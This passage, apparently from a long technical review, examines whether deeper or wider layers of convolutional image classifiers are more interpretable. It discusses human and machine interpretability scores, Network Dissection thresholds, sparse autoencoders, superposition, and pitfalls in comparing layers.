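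The heading for this result, "Deeper Layers are More Interpretable", fairly describes the long middle stretch. It would mislead someone choosing layers near either end, where the trend reverses, and a single correlation does not show these reversals. For example, a layer at a relative depth of 0.2 would probably be less interpretable than one at 0.02 or one at 0.8.

The differences are also small. The bin averages for all the layer types lie between about 0.78 and 0.90, and part of that range is due to differences between layer types. Units within a single network differ much more. In GoogLeNet, the averages of the highest- and lowest-scoring groups were 0.36 apart. A unit's depth is therefore a poor guide to how easy that unit will be to understand.

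### How these results can all hold

Concept counts measure the variety of patterns a layer detects, while the human scores (HIS) measure how clear those patterns are. For example, one layer of 100 units might detect ten colours, and another layer of the same size might detect 50 kinds of object. If every pattern is equally clear, the second layer has five times as many unique detectors but the same average HIS. VGG-16 could likewise gain 23 concepts between conv5_1 and conv5_3 without the patterns its units detect becoming any easier to recognise.

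The MIS rises with depth, but most of the nine networks in the human study showed no substantial trend. One possible explanation is sample size. A change of a few points is visible in an average over thousands of layers, but a study with a handful of units per layer could easily miss it.

Averaging over networks can also produce a trend that most of the networks don't have. Suppose that seven of nine networks score 0.85 at every depth, while the other two rise from 0.76 to 0.94. The average over all nine then rises steadily by four points, from 0.83 to 0.87, which matches none of the networks. The real networks may not be like this, but we can't rule it out from the published curve.

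Each layer also counts once in the curve, so a network with 200 layers has ten times the influence of one with 20. The collection includes vision transformers and other non-convolutional networks, and the curve combines their linear layers with the convolutional layers. Linear layers score slightly higher on average, so the curve would bend if the proportion of linear layers changed with depth, even if neither type's scores did.

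The MIS is probably biased towards features in later layers, which may account for a few points of the rise. Researchers could check this with the existing human data by testing whether the gap between HIS and MIS changes with relative depth.

The evidence is consistent with the claim that later layers of convolutional classifiers detect more kinds of object, and that units may, on average, become slightly easier to recognise over the middle of the network. None of these studies shows a large or steady rise in interpretability from the first layer of a typical network to the last.

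### Layer-by-layer results from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers also compare layers, though few of the comparisons concern SAEs on convolutional networks. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to write and repeatedly refine a description of a unit. The evaluation covers five models, including a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, with up to 100 units per layer from the first block to the last. It uses CoSy, a test that generates images from a description and checks whether they activate the unit more than ordinary images do. The score, called AUC, is 0.5 for a useless description and 1 if the generated images always activate the unit more than the ordinary ones.

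Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and textures, as in the older studies. The new method's average AUC stayed above 0.8 in every layer, while each of the three rival methods fell below 0.8 in at least one. If a better describing method can raise a layer's score, a low score may reflect a poor description of a clear feature, which makes it harder to rank layers by how well words describe their units. The layers may also differ despite all scoring above 0.8, because a description such as "something green" can score well without capturing exactly what the unit detects.

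Two other studies found a peak before the final layer. In the 2026 study of agricultural networks mentioned earlier, concept labels were generally most reliable in the middle layers. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several layers of DINO, an image model that learns without class labels, on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Both the MonoSemanticity Score and the description-based score were highest in layers before the final one.

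DINO is best known as a family of vision transformers, so this comparison is at most indirect evidence about convolutional networks. At every layer, the model's original features had a higher MonoSemanticity Score than the SAE latents but a lower description-based score, so whether the SAE made a layer more interpretable depends on which score is used. More of the original features' scores were undefined in earlier layers. An average that leaves out undefined scores would describe a smaller and possibly unusual set of features in those layers.

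Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, analysed ResNet-50 at many depths with a type of sparse autoencoder. They trained it on estimates of how much each channel raised or lowered the network's top answer (the channel's contribution), instead of on the channel's activation. For each of 50,000 ImageNet images, they summed each channel's contributions over all positions, and the autoencoder found groups of channels that tended to act together.

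In deeper layers, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels for each image but varied in more independent ways across classes. Groups found from contributions matched ImageNet classes better than groups found from activations, especially at intermediate depths. Melander and colleagues also found that changing the autoencoder's random seed had little effect on how accurately it reconstructed the contributions. None of these results measure whether people can understand the groups. How well a group matches a class is closer to a measure of class selectivity, which tends to rise with depth for separate reasons.

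Studies that apply SAEs to the activations of convolutional networks have mostly looked at one layer or described examples. Gorton gives one example of an interpretable latent from each early layer of InceptionV1, which shows that such latents exist in all of these layers but not how common they are. Gorton also explored one late layer, mixed5b, separately. Bozoukov studied later layers in 2025 but left automated interpretation of all the latents to future work.

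The newer studies cover even fewer layers. Sharma trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the last feature stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny and judged the latents by eye, starting from the 100 with the strongest top activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs with 16,384 latents, of which 16 could be active at once, on the output representations of a ResNet-18. It compares two ways of training the SAE by how consistent each latent's meaning is, but it does not compare layers.

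No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to score SAE latents at several depths of a convolutional network, repeat the training and give error bars for each layer. The closest figures come from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, who scored SAEs on one layer of GoogLeNet and one layer of ResNet-50. In the GoogLeNet layer, the original units already had an average MIS of 0.912, and the SAEs brought no clear benefit. In the ResNet-50 layer, the original average was 0.854, and an SAE with ten times as many latents as the layer had units reached 0.922.

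The two layers belong to different networks, so these results are not direct evidence about depth. They suggest, however, that a gap between layers can shrink or disappear when SAE latents replace the original units. The averages for the original units differ by nearly six points, whereas the best SAE in each case scored around 0.92.

The MIS also depends on the SAE's settings. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the researchers varied the penalty that limits how many latents are active. The MIS was 0.892 with an average of 233 latents active, 0.922 with 41, and 0.918 with 35. That range of 0.03 is large compared with the differences between layers. If the same penalty produced sparser latents in one layer than in another, it could create a trend across layers that has little to do with the network.

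### What might cause a real difference

Researchers have suggested several reasons why layers might truly differ, but have tested few of them across depth. The training task has the best support. Zhou and colleagues compared networks trained without human labels on 12 tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles, colouring grey pictures and predicting the sounds that go with video frames. All but one used AlexNet or a close relative. At the last convolutional layer, these networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. AlexNet trained on Places365 had the largest number of unique detectors of all the networks compared.

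The design and depth were nearly constant, so the difference must come largely from the training. The comparison does not show how each task shapes the whole curve, since the team did not compare every layer. It also does not show that people found the texture units less clear, because the score was again a count of concepts.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues provide evidence that the VGG-16 uses its late object detectors to classify scenes. The network was trained only on scene categories, yet one of its units responded to aeroplanes. For each scene category, the researchers switched off the 20 units in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for recognising it. Accuracy at telling that category from the others fell to 53% on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For ski resorts, the most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. This gives a reason for object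 detectors to form near the output of a scene classifier, where the network combines their responses to identify the scene.

Feature complexity is a more intuitive explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggested that the MIS of a ResNet-50 may have fallen over most of training because simple detectors for colours and shapes gave way to complex ones that are harder to understand. They showed example images from a few units whose scores had dropped sharply, which fit this idea but do not test it. Nobody in these studies measured feature complexity independently and checked whether it explained the scores of different layers.

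Complexity alone also can't explain how the MIS changes across much of the network. If later features are more complex and complex features are harder to understand, the MIS should fall with depth. It falls in the first fifth and the last tenth of the network but rises in between. Something else would have to outweigh complexity there, such as features that correspond more closely to familiar objects, the greater width of later layers, or the MIS being higher for features whose images share a subject.

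Chiaburu and colleagues cite neural collapse in support of their finding that scores peak before the final layer. Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier, late in training, to give nearly the same activations to all images of a class. This could make separate visual features harder to find in the last layers, which would fit the final drop in the MIS. But DINO is trained without class labels, so the usual account of neural collapse applies to it only loosely. The layer comparison also did not measure neural collapse.

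Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether people find a unit easier to understand if it responds at one clear spot in the image, or if it responds only rarely. Neither property predicted a unit's HIS well. In the convolutional networks, the rank correlation between HIS and the local contrast of a unit's activation maps lay between −0.24 and 0.14, and measures of sparsity did no better. Differences in contrast or sparsity between layers are therefore unlikely to explain much of a difference in HIS.

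The same authors attribute the strong trends in the two CLIP networks to pre-training on large datasets, which they suggest might help later layers at the expense of early ones. The comparison supports an effect of CLIP training as a whole, but it cannot isolate the amount of data, because the CLIP networks learned from different images and a different task as well as from more images (400 million instead of about one million). Captions may matter as much as scale, since they often name objects. Zhou and colleagues found many object detectors in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that had learned to caption images from a much smaller collection. To separate these causes, a researcher could train the same ResNet-50 on the same images, once with captions and once with class labels, then vary the number of images and score every layer over several training runs.

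## Making layers of different width comparable

The layers of a convolutional network usually differ in width, so a researcher who combines unit scores into a layer score has to decide whether having more units should raise that score. This decision can change which layer scores highest.

### Counts and shares

For example, Zhou and colleagues collected human judgements of units in the AlexNet trained on Places205. A unit counted as interpretable if raters accepted the description that people had written for it.

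| Layer | Units | Interpretable units | Share of units | Object units | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 59% | 2 | 2% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 49% | 22 | 9% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 64% | 109 | 28% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 67% | 127 | 33% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 76% | 114 | 45% |

Conv4 has the most interpretable units and conv5 the third most, but conv5 has the highest share of units that are interpretable. Conv2 has more than twice as many interpretable units as conv1 but a lower share. Even object units are most numerous in conv4, although they make up a larger share of conv5.

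The share of understandable units in a layer estimates how likely a person is to understand a unit picked at random from it, so it suits claims about how clear the layer's units are. The count is useful to someone who wants to know how many understandable units they can work with. Readers can check either kind of claim if a paper reports the share, the count and the layer's width.

### Why dividing by width does not fix unique detectors

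Networks can rank differently depending on whether unique detectors are reported as a count or as a ratio to layer width. When Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five designs, ResNet had the most unique detectors, but VGG had the most relative to its width. They preferred the count because it better reflects the variety of concepts a network detects.

The ratio looks like the fairer measure, but it penalises wide layers. Suppose there are K concepts and each interpretable unit matches one of them at random, with equal probability. One unit misses a given concept with probability 1 − 1/K, and n units all miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. The expected number of different concepts matched is therefore

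K · [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ]

As an example, consider layers in which half the units are interpretable and each of those matches one of 100 concepts at random. A layer with 256 units has 128 interpretable units, which match about 72 different concepts. A layer with 768 units has 384, which match about 98. The wider layer matches about a third more concepts, but the ratio of concepts to units drops from 28% to 13%. The units are equally clear in both layers, so neither difference reflects a change in clarity. The ratio falls because most of the added interpretable units match concepts that the layer already had.

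A better remedy is to draw the same number of units at random from every layer, count the different concepts among them, and average over many draws. With 96 units from each of the two layers in the example, the expected count is about 38 in both. If every unit already has a label, there is no need to simulate the draws. For a layer of N units, of which N_c match concept c, the expected count in a sample of m units is

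Σ [1 − C(N − N_c, m) / C(N, m)], summed over all concepts

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ecologists call this rarefaction and use it to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes.

The ranking of layers can depend on the sample size, m. For example, if half of layer A's units are interpretable but cover only 20 concepts, while a quarter of layer B's units are interpretable and cover 200, a sample of 40 units would cover about 13 concepts in A and 10 in B. A sample of 96 would cover about 18 in A and 23 in B. It is therefore safer to report the expected count at several sample sizes, up to the width of the narrowest layer.

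### Superposition

Drawing equal samples corrects the counting, but width may also affect how clear the units are. The usual argument for this is based on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a layer with m units can have at most m feature directions at right angles to each other, so if it represents more features than that, some directions overlap and a readout of one feature picks up part of another.

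Many researchers expect wider layers to be more interpretable because their features are less likely to share units. For example, a layer with two units might represent three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The first unit's activation is 1 when only the first feature is present and 0.7 when only the third is, so its top images could show two unrelated patterns. With a third unit, each feature could have its own unit.

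How crowded a layer is depends on its width relative to the number of features it has to represent. Features that share units interfere less when they are rare, because they seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) accordingly predicts more superposition as features become sparser, and notes that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic units in its later layers. Those layers also tend to be wider, but a late layer with eight times as many units as an early one can still be more crowded if it represents twenty times as many features. There is some evidence of crowding in early layers too, where Gorton used sparse autoencoders to split several polysemantic units into clearer features.

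Even a layer with plenty of units can have some that are hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues point out that units also respond to several features when the feature directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the units. For example, if two features have directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), the first unit responds equally to both.

Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5. A rotation keeps all the information and the width, but it replaces each unit with a mixture of the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. When the team retrained the later layers of a similar AlexNet, the network reached almost the same accuracy with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%). The interpretability of units therefore depends on how closely training aligns features with individual units, which may differ between layers.

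### What happens when width changes

The most direct support for the width prediction comes from small artificial networks whose features are known in advance. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. They varied the number of neurons between input and output, and called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to the features. Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons, and a network with modestly more neurons than features could give every feature its own neuron.

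Width alone did not determine how many neurons were monosemantic. Networks with 1,024 neurons that differed only in learning rate had the same error but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the run with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one dedicated neuron and five had two, so 513 neurons, about half of the total, were monosemantic. Doubling the number of neurons again would probably have lowered that share, because nearly every feature already had a neuron.

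A wider network usually has more weights, which could explain an improvement. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) avoided this by splitting each neuron into several and dividing its input connections among them, which kept the number of nonzero weights the same. In a test on a logical formula with eight clauses, a network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Doubling the number of neurons raised accuracy to 99.4% when the split followed the clauses and 88.7% when it was random, and features interfered less. The benefit was smaller when the original network was already wide. Accuracy also rose in image classifiers, including one with convolutional layers, but there the researchers widened the classifier on top of those layers. Higher accuracy also does not show that people would find the units clearer.

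In the main experiment on convolutional layers, Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units and found many more unique detectors. In another version, they also tripled the width of conv2, conv3 and conv4 and found more unique detectors in all the convolutional layers. They had also removed the fully connected layers and averaged each conv5 channel over the image, so these networks differed from the standard AlexNet in more than width. The fair comparison would be with a 256-unit network that had the same other changes.

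Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few unique detectors. Bau, Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached a limit on how many concepts it can separate, or that only a limited number of concepts help to classify scenes. But the count would level off even if the added units were as clear as the old ones. In the example with 100 concepts, widening the layer from 768 to 2,048 units raises the expected count only from 98 to almost exactly 100, even though half the units are interpretable at both widths. Researchers would need the share of interpretable units at each width to find out whether extra width makes units clearer.

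The broadest evidence comes from the MIS. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared each layer's width with that of other layers of the same type in its network, then grouped the layers into five bins of relative width. For convolutional and linear layers, the average MIS of each bin correlated with relative width at 0.94. Across individual layers the correlation was only 0.26, so relative width accounts for about 7% of the variation between layers, and averaging within bins removed most of the rest. The researchers treat the result as a hint and warn that something related to width, such as depth, could explain it.

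The results for batch normalization layers are another reason for caution. Their correlation between width and MIS was 0.41 over the bins and 0.06 over individual layers. In a trained network, batch normalization only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. If it directly follows a convolution, it has the same width and either preserves or exactly reverses the ranking of images by mean activation. Either way, its MIS is the same as the convolution's, as long as the layer doesn't include the activation function that follows. Normalization therefore can't explain why the correlations for convolutional and batch normalization layers differ so much. The more likely reason is that the two groups contain different networks and layers, which suggests that the link between width and MIS depends heavily on the sample.

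The human study also allows a rough comparison of widths, because its nine networks included a ResNet-50 and a wider version with the same number of layers. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no practically relevant difference in HIS between any of the networks. But they had planned the sample to detect differences of about ten percentage points, and the five width bins differ by less than that in average MIS. The human data are therefore evidence against a large effect of width, but they don't rule out a small one.

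### Separating width from depth

In many networks the later layers are wider, so a trend with depth may be a trend with width, or the reverse. The simplest way to separate them is to compare layers of equal width. AlexNet has two such pairs. Between conv2 and conv5, both with 256 units, the share of interpretable units rises from 49% to 76%. Between conv3 and conv4, both with 384, it rises from 64% to 67%. The share also rises from conv4 to conv5, although conv5 is narrower. Width therefore can't explain the rise from conv2 to conv5 in this network, but these figures come from one training run, and only one pair shows a large rise.

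ResNets offer more layers of equal width. A ResNet-50 consists of 16 blocks in four stages, and each block contains one 3 × 3 convolution:

| Stage | Blocks | Width of each 3 × 3 convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 128 |
| 3 | 6 | 256 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 |

The six 3 × 3 convolutions in stage 3 have the same width and kernel size, so width can't explain a trend among them. The first block of a stage is best left out or reported separately, because the resolution changes there. If scores rise within several stages, depth probably matters. If they are flat within stages and jump between them, the cause could be width or resolution, since both change together. Comparing layers within a stage can't measure the full difference between the start and end of the network, because each stage covers only part of it.

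Another option is to vary the width of one layer and keep the depth fixed. A researcher could train the same network with 128, 256 or 512 units in that layer, repeat each version with several seeds, and score the layer and its neighbours. Scoring the neighbours matters because widening a layer may shift features into it from elsewhere in the network. This gives stronger evidence than comparing existing layers, but it requires training many networks.

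A regression can use all the layers at once:

score = a + b · depth + c · log₂(width) + error

The coefficient b is the change in score from the first layer to the last at constant width, and c is the change for each doubling of width at constant depth. The two effects are hard to separate if depth and width rise together. If the correlation between depth and width is r, the standard error of b is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

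For the 16 convolutions of size 3 × 3 in a ResNet-50, r is 0.96, which makes the standard error about 3.5 times what it would be if r were 0. Offsetting this increase would take about twelve times as many layers with the same pattern of widths. A regression on these layers can't separate depth from width unless one of the effects is very large.

Adding the other two convolutions in each block lowers r to 0.73, but the estimate for width would then depend largely on comparing the last convolution in each block with the other two, because it is four times as wide. The last convolution also has a 1 × 1 kernel, and the network adds its output to the block's input. The regression would attribute any effect of these differences to width.

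A better solution is to combine networks whose widths change in different ways. AlexNet narrows at the end, VGG-16 has 512 units in each of its last six convolutional layers, and ResNets keep widening. Each network should have its own constant a, so that a network with wide layers and more interpretable features overall doesn't create a false effect of width. In AlexNet alone, the correlation r between depth and log width is only about 0.66, but five layers are too few to estimate three coefficients reliably.

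### Which units to score

When scoring every unit is impractical, the sampling method determines how many units come from each layer. The 3 × 3 convolutions of a ResNet-50 have 3,776 units, with 5% in the first three layers and 41% in the last three. A random sample of 84 units from the whole pool would include about four from the first three layers and 34 from the last three. Drawing a layer first and then a unit within it, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did, would give about 16 from each group.

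With either method, the average for each layer is unbiased if units are drawn at random within that layer, but the first method makes the averages for early layers much less precise. Bias arises when a researcher pools the units and describes the result as an average over layers. Fixing the number of units per layer in advance is the simplest approach for comparing layers.

A layer's score should use only randomly chosen units, not hand-picked ones. In the first human experiment on InceptionV1, one unit in five had been chosen because it looked interpretable. If such units score 98% and random ones 88%, including them raises a layer's average from 88% to 90%. An equal increase in every layer wouldn't affect the comparison, but clear units may be easier to find at some depths than at others. Leaving out units that never activate also changes the sample, and the share of such units may differ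 between layers.

Layers should also be of the same type, since a mix of types that changes with depth can itself create a trend. In the 835 networks, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that convolutions had a higher average MIS than batch normalization, and batch normalization had a higher average than layer normalization. The differences were small but statistically significant. Scoring both a convolution and the batch normalization right after it would also often count the same units twice. It is cleanest to compare one kind of layer, such as the 3 × 3 convolutions, and record it at the same point in every block, always before or always after the activation function.

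Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel sampled a mix of layer types from most of the convolutional networks in their human study, but only the last layers of each Inception block from GoogLeNet. This makes GoogLeNet's depth trend harder to compare with those of the other networks.

### Matching sparse autoencoders

The researcher chooses the width of an SAE's dictionary, and that choice affects the latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific ones in a larger SAE, with little overlap between them. For example, a latent for dogs might become separate latents for different breeds. For medical images, *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared SAE dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the layer. The smallest gave broader, less interpretable features, while the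 largest encouraged splitting and had many more dead latents, which never activate. Two layers' scores may therefore differ only because their dictionaries are different sizes.

*IRIS* (2026), a study of vision transformers, matched SAEs across depth by using 2,048 latents, the same 256 images, 2,000 training steps and the same sparsity penalty for every block of every model. All blocks in the usual vision transformer have the same width, so a fixed dictionary size also gives a fixed ratio of latents to layer width. In a convolutional network whose layers differ in width, a study can fix only one of these. For example, 2,048 latents is 32 times the width of a 64-unit layer but only four times the width of a 512-unit layer. There is no reason to think either rule gives each layer the right number of latents for its features, so a careful comparison would try both and check whether the ranking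 of layers stays the same.

SAEs trained with the same penalty coefficient λ can differ in sparsity if their layers' activations differ in size. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' activations. If all activations in a layer are c times as large, the error term grows by a factor of c² but the penalty term only by a factor of c. This is equivalent to training on the original activations with a coefficient of λ/c. An SAE for a layer with activations ten times as large is therefore effectively trained with a tenth of the penalty, and will tend to use more latents at once. This matters because the MIS of SAE latents varied by 0.03 in a single ResNet-50 layer when only the penalty changed. Researchers can rescale every layer's activations to the same average size, then adjust the penalty until the average number of active latents per position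 is equal across layers. Matching the number is easier with an SAE that allows a fixed number of active latents.

SAEs with the same number of active latents per position can still differ in how many distinct latents they use per image. With the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels, a ResNet-50 has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions in its first stage and 7 × 7 = 49 in its last. With 32 active latents at each position, an early SAE can therefore use far more distinct latents on one image than a late one. This affects any score that treats a latent as active if it fires anywhere in the image.

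The first stage also has 64 times as many positions per image as the last, so an SAE trained on all of them gets 64 times as many activation vectors from the same images. Drawing 49 random positions per image from every layer gives each SAE the same number of vectors from the same images.

Even with equal dictionaries and equal sparsity, one SAE may reconstruct its layer much better than another. If the latents explain 95% of the variance in one layer and 70% in the other, their average scores leave out much more of the second layer. Making the reconstruction quality equal would mean giving up one of the other two conditions, so it is better to report the explained variance next to each layer's score.

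## Checking thresholds, sparse activations and baselines

The interpretability ranking of two layers of the same width and type can still reverse when a researcher changes a threshold, treats inactive units differently or subtracts the score of an untrained network. Most checks for these effects take little extra compute because they reuse activations from the main experiment.

### How the 0.04 cut treats common concepts

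Network Dissection marks the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and counts the unit as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. Together, these two numbers limit how common a concept can be. Let q be the share of all pixels that the unit marks and c the share that the concept covers. If c is larger than q, the overlap is at most q and the union is at least c, so

IoU ≤ q / c

With q = 0.005, this ceiling drops to 0.04 when c = 0.005 / 0.04 = 0.125, so no unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, even if every pixel the unit marks belongs to that concept.

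Less common concepts can pass, but the cut is much stricter for some than for others. If a fraction p of the marked pixels lies on the concept, the IoU is pq / (c + q − pq). Setting this equal to 0.04 gives the fraction a unit needs:

p = 0.04 · (c + q) / (1.04 · q)

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Marked pixels that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
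| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 15% | 0.03 | Impossible |

The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the unit marks 0.5% of the pixels in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues compare a unit with a concept only on images that have labels of the concept's type, and a unit may be unusually active on those images. If half the images had such labels and the unit was active only on them, q would be 1% and the limit would rise from 12.5% to 25%. The method also finds the threshold on the small activation map but applies it to the enlarged one, which changes the marked share a little.

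For colours the simplification is nearly exact, because every pixel in the dataset has one of eleven colour names. An average colour therefore covers 9.1% of the pixels, and a unit passes only if 74% of its marked pixels have that colour. In photographs, black and grey are probably far more common than pink or purple, so some colours may cover a larger share of pixels than the limit. A perfect detector for such a colour would get either no label or the wrong one. This mainly affects early layers, where colour units are most common. When Bau, Zhu and colleagues marked the top 1% of positions instead, they doubled the limit to 25%, which could change the count for an early layer even if the network stayed the same.

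### How a cut can reverse two layers

Suppose that each unit's best IoU follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in layer A, and a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in layer B. Above a cut of 0.04, layer A has 69% of its units and layer B has 66%. Above a cut of 0.10, layer A has 1% and layer B has 21%. The order switches at a cut of about 0.043, barely above the standard one. (A real IoU can't be negative, as some values in layer B would be here, but counting those as zero doesn't change the shares.)

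Zhou and colleagues report that moving the cut changes the number of detectors but leaves the relative order of networks stable. The order of layers may be less stable, because the mix of concepts changes with depth. At a cut of 0.10, the limit on a concept's share of pixels falls from 12.5% to 5%, which would rule out an average colour. Raising the cut therefore removes colour detectors first, and early layers lose the most.

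Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that 0.04 is high enough to mean much. He calls it "surprisingly low" and notes that it comes without a justification and that even the best units shown in the original paper reach an IoU of only 0.30. The ceiling on IoU partly answers this objection. A unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't exceed 0.10 on a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every marked pixel is correct. But the objection holds for rarer concepts, where a unit can pass the threshold with about 90% of its marked pixels outside the concept.

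Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, separately checked units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They ran the networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were of buses, and counted the buses among the 100 photographs that activated each unit most. In a VGG-16 trained on Places365, two units with an IoU of 0.15 had 45 and 53 buses, while two with an IoU of 0.04 had 12 and 8.

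A random set of 100 photographs would include 0.3 bus photographs on average, so even the units at the cut responded selectively to buses. But about nine in ten of their top photographs came from other classes. Some of those may have had a bus in the background, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. The two measures agreed much less closely elsewhere. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the bus unit with the highest IoU (0.11) had no bus photographs in its top 100.

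A comparison of layers is more convincing if it shows the share of units above every IoU threshold from, say, 0.02 to 0.15. If one layer's curve is higher throughout, the choice of threshold doesn't affect which layer ranks higher. If the curves cross, the paper should report where, and the median IoU of each layer would help readers judge the difference.

### Harder queries and scores near the ceiling

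The two-choice task has a less visible threshold, which is how extreme the query images are. In the standard version, the strongly activating query is one of the unit's top 200 images out of about 1.28 million. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment on two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and one trained with CLIP, with queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations. They kept the reference images as extreme as before.

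A query image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of images do, but about 12,800 images activate it even more. Using queries at this percentile made people's accuracy drop sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic reference images, accuracy was close to chance even at the 99th. The versions didn't all use the same units, but the 63 units they shared showed the same decline.

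The harder queries might have been unfair if a unit responded strongly to one pattern and moderately to another, because the queries could then show a different pattern from the references. The researchers checked the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units, and each had a single peak with a smooth tail and no separate group of strongly activating images. This makes a sudden change of pattern less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two patterns can blend into one smooth distribution.

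Units with high scores in the easy task did not necessarily keep them in the harder ones, which is the most important result for comparing layers. How far a unit's score fell was not strongly related to its original score. Two layers with the same average HIS could therefore differ a lot on ordinary images, and two with different averages could swap ranks. The researchers plotted each unit's drop against its layer's position, but with so few units per layer, the plot can show only a large effect of depth.

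Easy queries also push many scores towards the top of the scale, where differences shrink. This happens in the MIS because its formula converts the difference between the two queries' similarity margins into a probability. Raising that difference from 0.08 to 0.16 increases the probability from 0.62 to 0.73, but raising it from 0.48 to 0.56 increases the probability only from 0.95 to 0.97. The same improvement in similarity therefore raises the score about six times as much for an unclear unit as for a clear one.

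Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found this kind of compression across their 835 models. The 95th percentile of unit scores was about 0.95 in every model, and most of the difference between models came from the lower end. In the models with the most varied units, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5. A layer's average score can therefore depend mostly on how many unclear units it has, and be a poor guide to whether its best units are clearer than another layer's.

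One remedy is to report the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile for each layer. When the researchers grouped layers by relative width, all three rose with width in convolutional and linear layers, so the trend in the average did not come only from a few bad units. Another remedy is to average the similarity differences before converting them into probabilities. A third is to use harder queries. The researchers also computed the MIS with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which gave much lower scores and left more room below the maximum. Queries that are too hard create the opposite problem, because every layer then scores close to 0.5.

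### Latents that fire too rarely for the procedure

The standard procedures rely on each unit being active fairly often. This is usually true of channels in a convolutional layer but often false of SAE latents, and the resulting errors can be large.

A latent might fire at 0.1% of positions and be exactly zero everywhere else. Network Dissection sets the threshold at the value that the latent exceeds at 0.5% of positions. Since the latent is zero at 99.9% of them, a program that computes the 99.5th percentile will return zero. Zhou and colleagues define the marked region as all pixels where the activation is greater than or equal to the threshold, so a threshold of zero marks every pixel of every image.

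The IoU of such a latent with any concept is c, the concept's share of the pixels. Every concept that covers more than 4% of the pixels would then pass, and the latent would get the label of the most common one. A layer full of rare latents could have a very high share of "interpretable" latents, all with the same meaningless label. The number of unique detectors would hardly rise, so a large gap between the number of interpretable latents and the number of unique detectors is a warning sign.

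Researchers should therefore check whether their code uses "greater than or equal to" or "greater than". The second is better because it marks only pixels where the latent is active. However, enlarging the map by interpolation spreads a single active position into its inactive neighbours, so the region above zero can still be up to four times too large. A clearly positive threshold, such as the median of the latent's nonzero activations, is safer. The marked share q will then vary between latents, and so will the highest IoU each can reach.

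An SAE's settings show whether the problem is likely. If 32 latents are active at each position and the dictionary has 2,048, the average latent fires at 1.6% of positions, well above 0.5%. With 16,384 latents, the average is 0.2%, and most thresholds will probably be zero. A study that makes every dictionary 32 times as wide as its layer can include both cases, since a 64-unit early layer gets 2,048 latents and a 512-unit late layer gets 16,384. The error would then affect mostly the late layer and could look like a trend with depth.

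Rare firing causes a different problem in the two-choice task. The procedure needs the 200 images that activate a latent least, but a latent that is silent on 90% of ImageNet's training set has more than a million images tied at zero. The choice of 200 then depends on how the program sorts ties. If it keeps tied images in file order and the files are stored by class, all 200 could show the same kind of animal. The weakly activating query would then closely resemble the weakly activating references, and people could answer by elimination without understanding the latent.

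Choosing among the tied images at random avoids this. For the network's own units, another option is to record activations before the step that sets negative values to zero, since ties are rare at that point.

The strongly activating side can fail too. The 180 strongest images all serve as references, so a latent that fires on fewer than 181 images has no active queries. Both queries in every task then have zero activation, and the correct answer is arbitrary. This affects only extremely rare latents on a set of 1.28 million images, but on 50,000 images it affects every latent that fires on less than about 0.36% of them. Such latents would score close to 0.5 however clear they are, so they need to be tested on more images or reported in a separate category.

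### High selectivity from a few active images

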